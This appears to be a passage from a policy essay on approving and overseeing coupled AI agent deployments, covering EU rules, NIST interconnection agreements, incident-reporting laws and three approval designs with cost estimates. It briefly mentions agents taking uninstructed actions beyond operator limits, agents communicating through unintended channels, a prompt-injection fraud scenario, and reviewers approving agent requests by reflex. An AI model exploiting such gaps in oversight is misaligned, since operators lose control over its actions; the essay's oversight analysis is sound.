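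Since 2 December 2026, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content, which could help with the loop between chatbots and search tools. A search tool could use the marks to avoid counting two AI-written pages as independent sources, but the mark is lost when a person retypes a chatbot's answer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The office will find it hard to investigate harms that involve several systems unless someone can tell it how the systems were connected.

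### Agreements between connected government systems

US government agencies can deal with couplings more directly. When two separately authorised systems exchange information, their owners can sign an agreement about the connection. NIST's guide, *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (SP 800-47, 2021), covers planning, setting up, maintaining and ending an exchange. If one official authorises both systems, then under NIST's catalogue of security controls the owners can instead describe the connection in each system's security plan.

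Either document would have given someone a reason to ask what B does with A's notes. But these agreements are mainly about protecting information, and a secure connection would still deliver the fraudster's account number to B. Each agreement also typically covers only one connection, so if A passes information to B and B passes it to another agency's system, both agreements could be valid without anyone having considered the whole route.

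### Safety frameworks for models

AI developers' own safety frameworks focus on individual models. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. This is a sensible way to manage dangers that a model poses wherever it runs, but it does little to address the payment fraud, which requires no dangerous capability.

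Thresholds for single models may also miss what a group of models can do. Reid and colleagues cite a warning by Tomašev and colleagues that specialised agents could acquire a dangerous capability together even if none crosses a threshold alone. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board may be an early example.

### The October 2026 practices

After the summer's incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

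Several of the practices concern couplings. Organisations should limit communication between agents to intended channels, use infrastructure only once where possible, look for places where agents could leave something behind or communicate without permission, and be able to stop agents quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the guidance also recommends that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. An executive above both teams could settle a dispute between the owners of two connected agents.

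The guidance defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by "the operator". Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, but neither agent in the payment fraud broke a rule. If the fraudster had used a prompt injection, the agents' actions would count as instructed, and NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition suits a document about agents that exceed their instructions, but a company that used it to decide what to record would miss the payment fraud with or without a prompt injection.

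### Whether one company's report would reveal the harm

Two US states also have laws requiring developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, starting in January 2027. A €4,800 fraud is far less serious than the events California's definition covers, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

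Reporting can fail even when an injury is serious. Suppose one company's agent records a patient's dose as "5", meaning milligrams, another company's agent reads it as 5 millilitres, and the patient is seriously injured. The first developer's records show that its agent entered the right number, and the second developer's show that its agent used the number it received. Both developers might conclude that their own product had worked, and any report they filed would not explain the injury.

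The EU definition of a serious incident is somewhat better suited to this case, because it includes harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Both developers could then have something to report under the high-risk rules. An authority that received both reports would still have to recognise that they concerned the same patient. A field on the form for other systems involved would help, as would a common reference number from the hospital.

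Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to identify the agent that caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two problems. In the last case, investigators can attribute the harm only to the whole group of agents, so a form on which each developer must name the cause in its own system will produce misleading answers.

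A one-sided report can still be useful if it prompts others to check their records. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. The October practices recommend a channel for affected outsiders, who may have the missing half of the evidence, to report problems to the operator. But Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record harms that have already become public. Companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures they catch internally, which are often the most useful to learn from.

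### Three designs for approval

A company could review every combination, let an approval lapse when the deployment's surroundings change, or keep a registry of which deployments are coupled. The figures below compare the work each option takes. They are invented, and assume 20 deployments that each change four times a year, two hours per review and 15 minutes per registry update.

| Design | Calculation | Hours a year |
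|---|---|---|
| Review every affected pair after each change | 80 changes × 19 pairs × 2 hours | 3,040 |
| Review only pairs that share a file, account or credential | 80 changes × 3 pairs × 2 hours | 480 |
| Review a deployment when one of three named assumptions changes, on average every two years for each assumption | 20 deployments × 3 assumptions × 0.5 × 2 hours | 60 |
| Update a registry after each change | 80 changes × 0.25 hours | 20 |

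**Reviewing every combination** would have made someone consider A and B together, whichever came second. But reviewing even just the pairs would take nearly two full-time employees, and could miss failures that only occur when three deployments interact. The main objection is that reviewing every combination would slow down useful deployments to prevent rarely observed hazards. Reid and colleagues write that many agents already get stuck at the experimental stage because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise. Requiring approval for every combination would make this worse.

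A review is worth its cost if q × L > c, where q is the chance that it prevents a harmful combination, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. If two hours of work cost €150 and the loss would be €100,000, q has to be above 0.15%. If the review also delays a useful agent and costs the company another €3,000, q has to be above 3.15%. No good estimate of q exists for separate deployments. Few cases are known, which suggests that q is low, but this is weak evidence because companies seldom look for such cases or report them. The case against review is convincing for a pair of agents that can only draft text, but much less so for an agent that can move large sums and reads what other agents write.

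**Approval that lapses** takes less work because a review happens only when it may matter. Carmakers check written assumptions, and this approach adds an automatic consequence when one no longer holds. If an administrator gave A permission to write to the notes, B would switch to proposing payments for an employee to approve, so suppliers could still be paid during the review.

This design protects only against changes that someone named and can detect. B's reviewer might have listed new payment tools and forgotten the notes. If the reviewer lists too many things, approvals will lapse constantly, and staff may start renewing them without reading them. Reid and colleagues describe this effect in people who approve agents' actions, who scrutinize repeated requests less and less until they approve them by reflex. A company can reduce the problem by naming only assumptions whose failure would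 remove a safeguard, and by counting how often a renewal leads to any change.

**A registry of couplings** would list which deployments can read or write each shared file, call each other or use the same credentials, and name an owner for each connection. Before approving A, a reviewer could look up the shared notes file and see that B reads it. The registry is easy to update, but someone still has to decide what to do about each entry. It would also give an attacker a useful map of the company's systems.

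A registry is most likely to leave out couplings that nobody planned, such as the shared cache at Cline. Generating the entries from actual permissions and access logs would catch more of these than asking each team to fill in a form.

The designs work better together. The registry can show that a new deployment affects an assumption in an existing approval, the approval can lapse, and a reviewer can then examine only the affected combination. Inside one company, software can do everything except the final review. Between companies, a contract can require each side to announce changes the other has named as important. Clari/Salesloft already publishes its new subprocessors, but a notice on a web page doesn't pause anything if the customer doesn't read it. On the open internet, nobody has to send a notice, so an approval there shouldn't depend on who or what writes the pages an agent reads.
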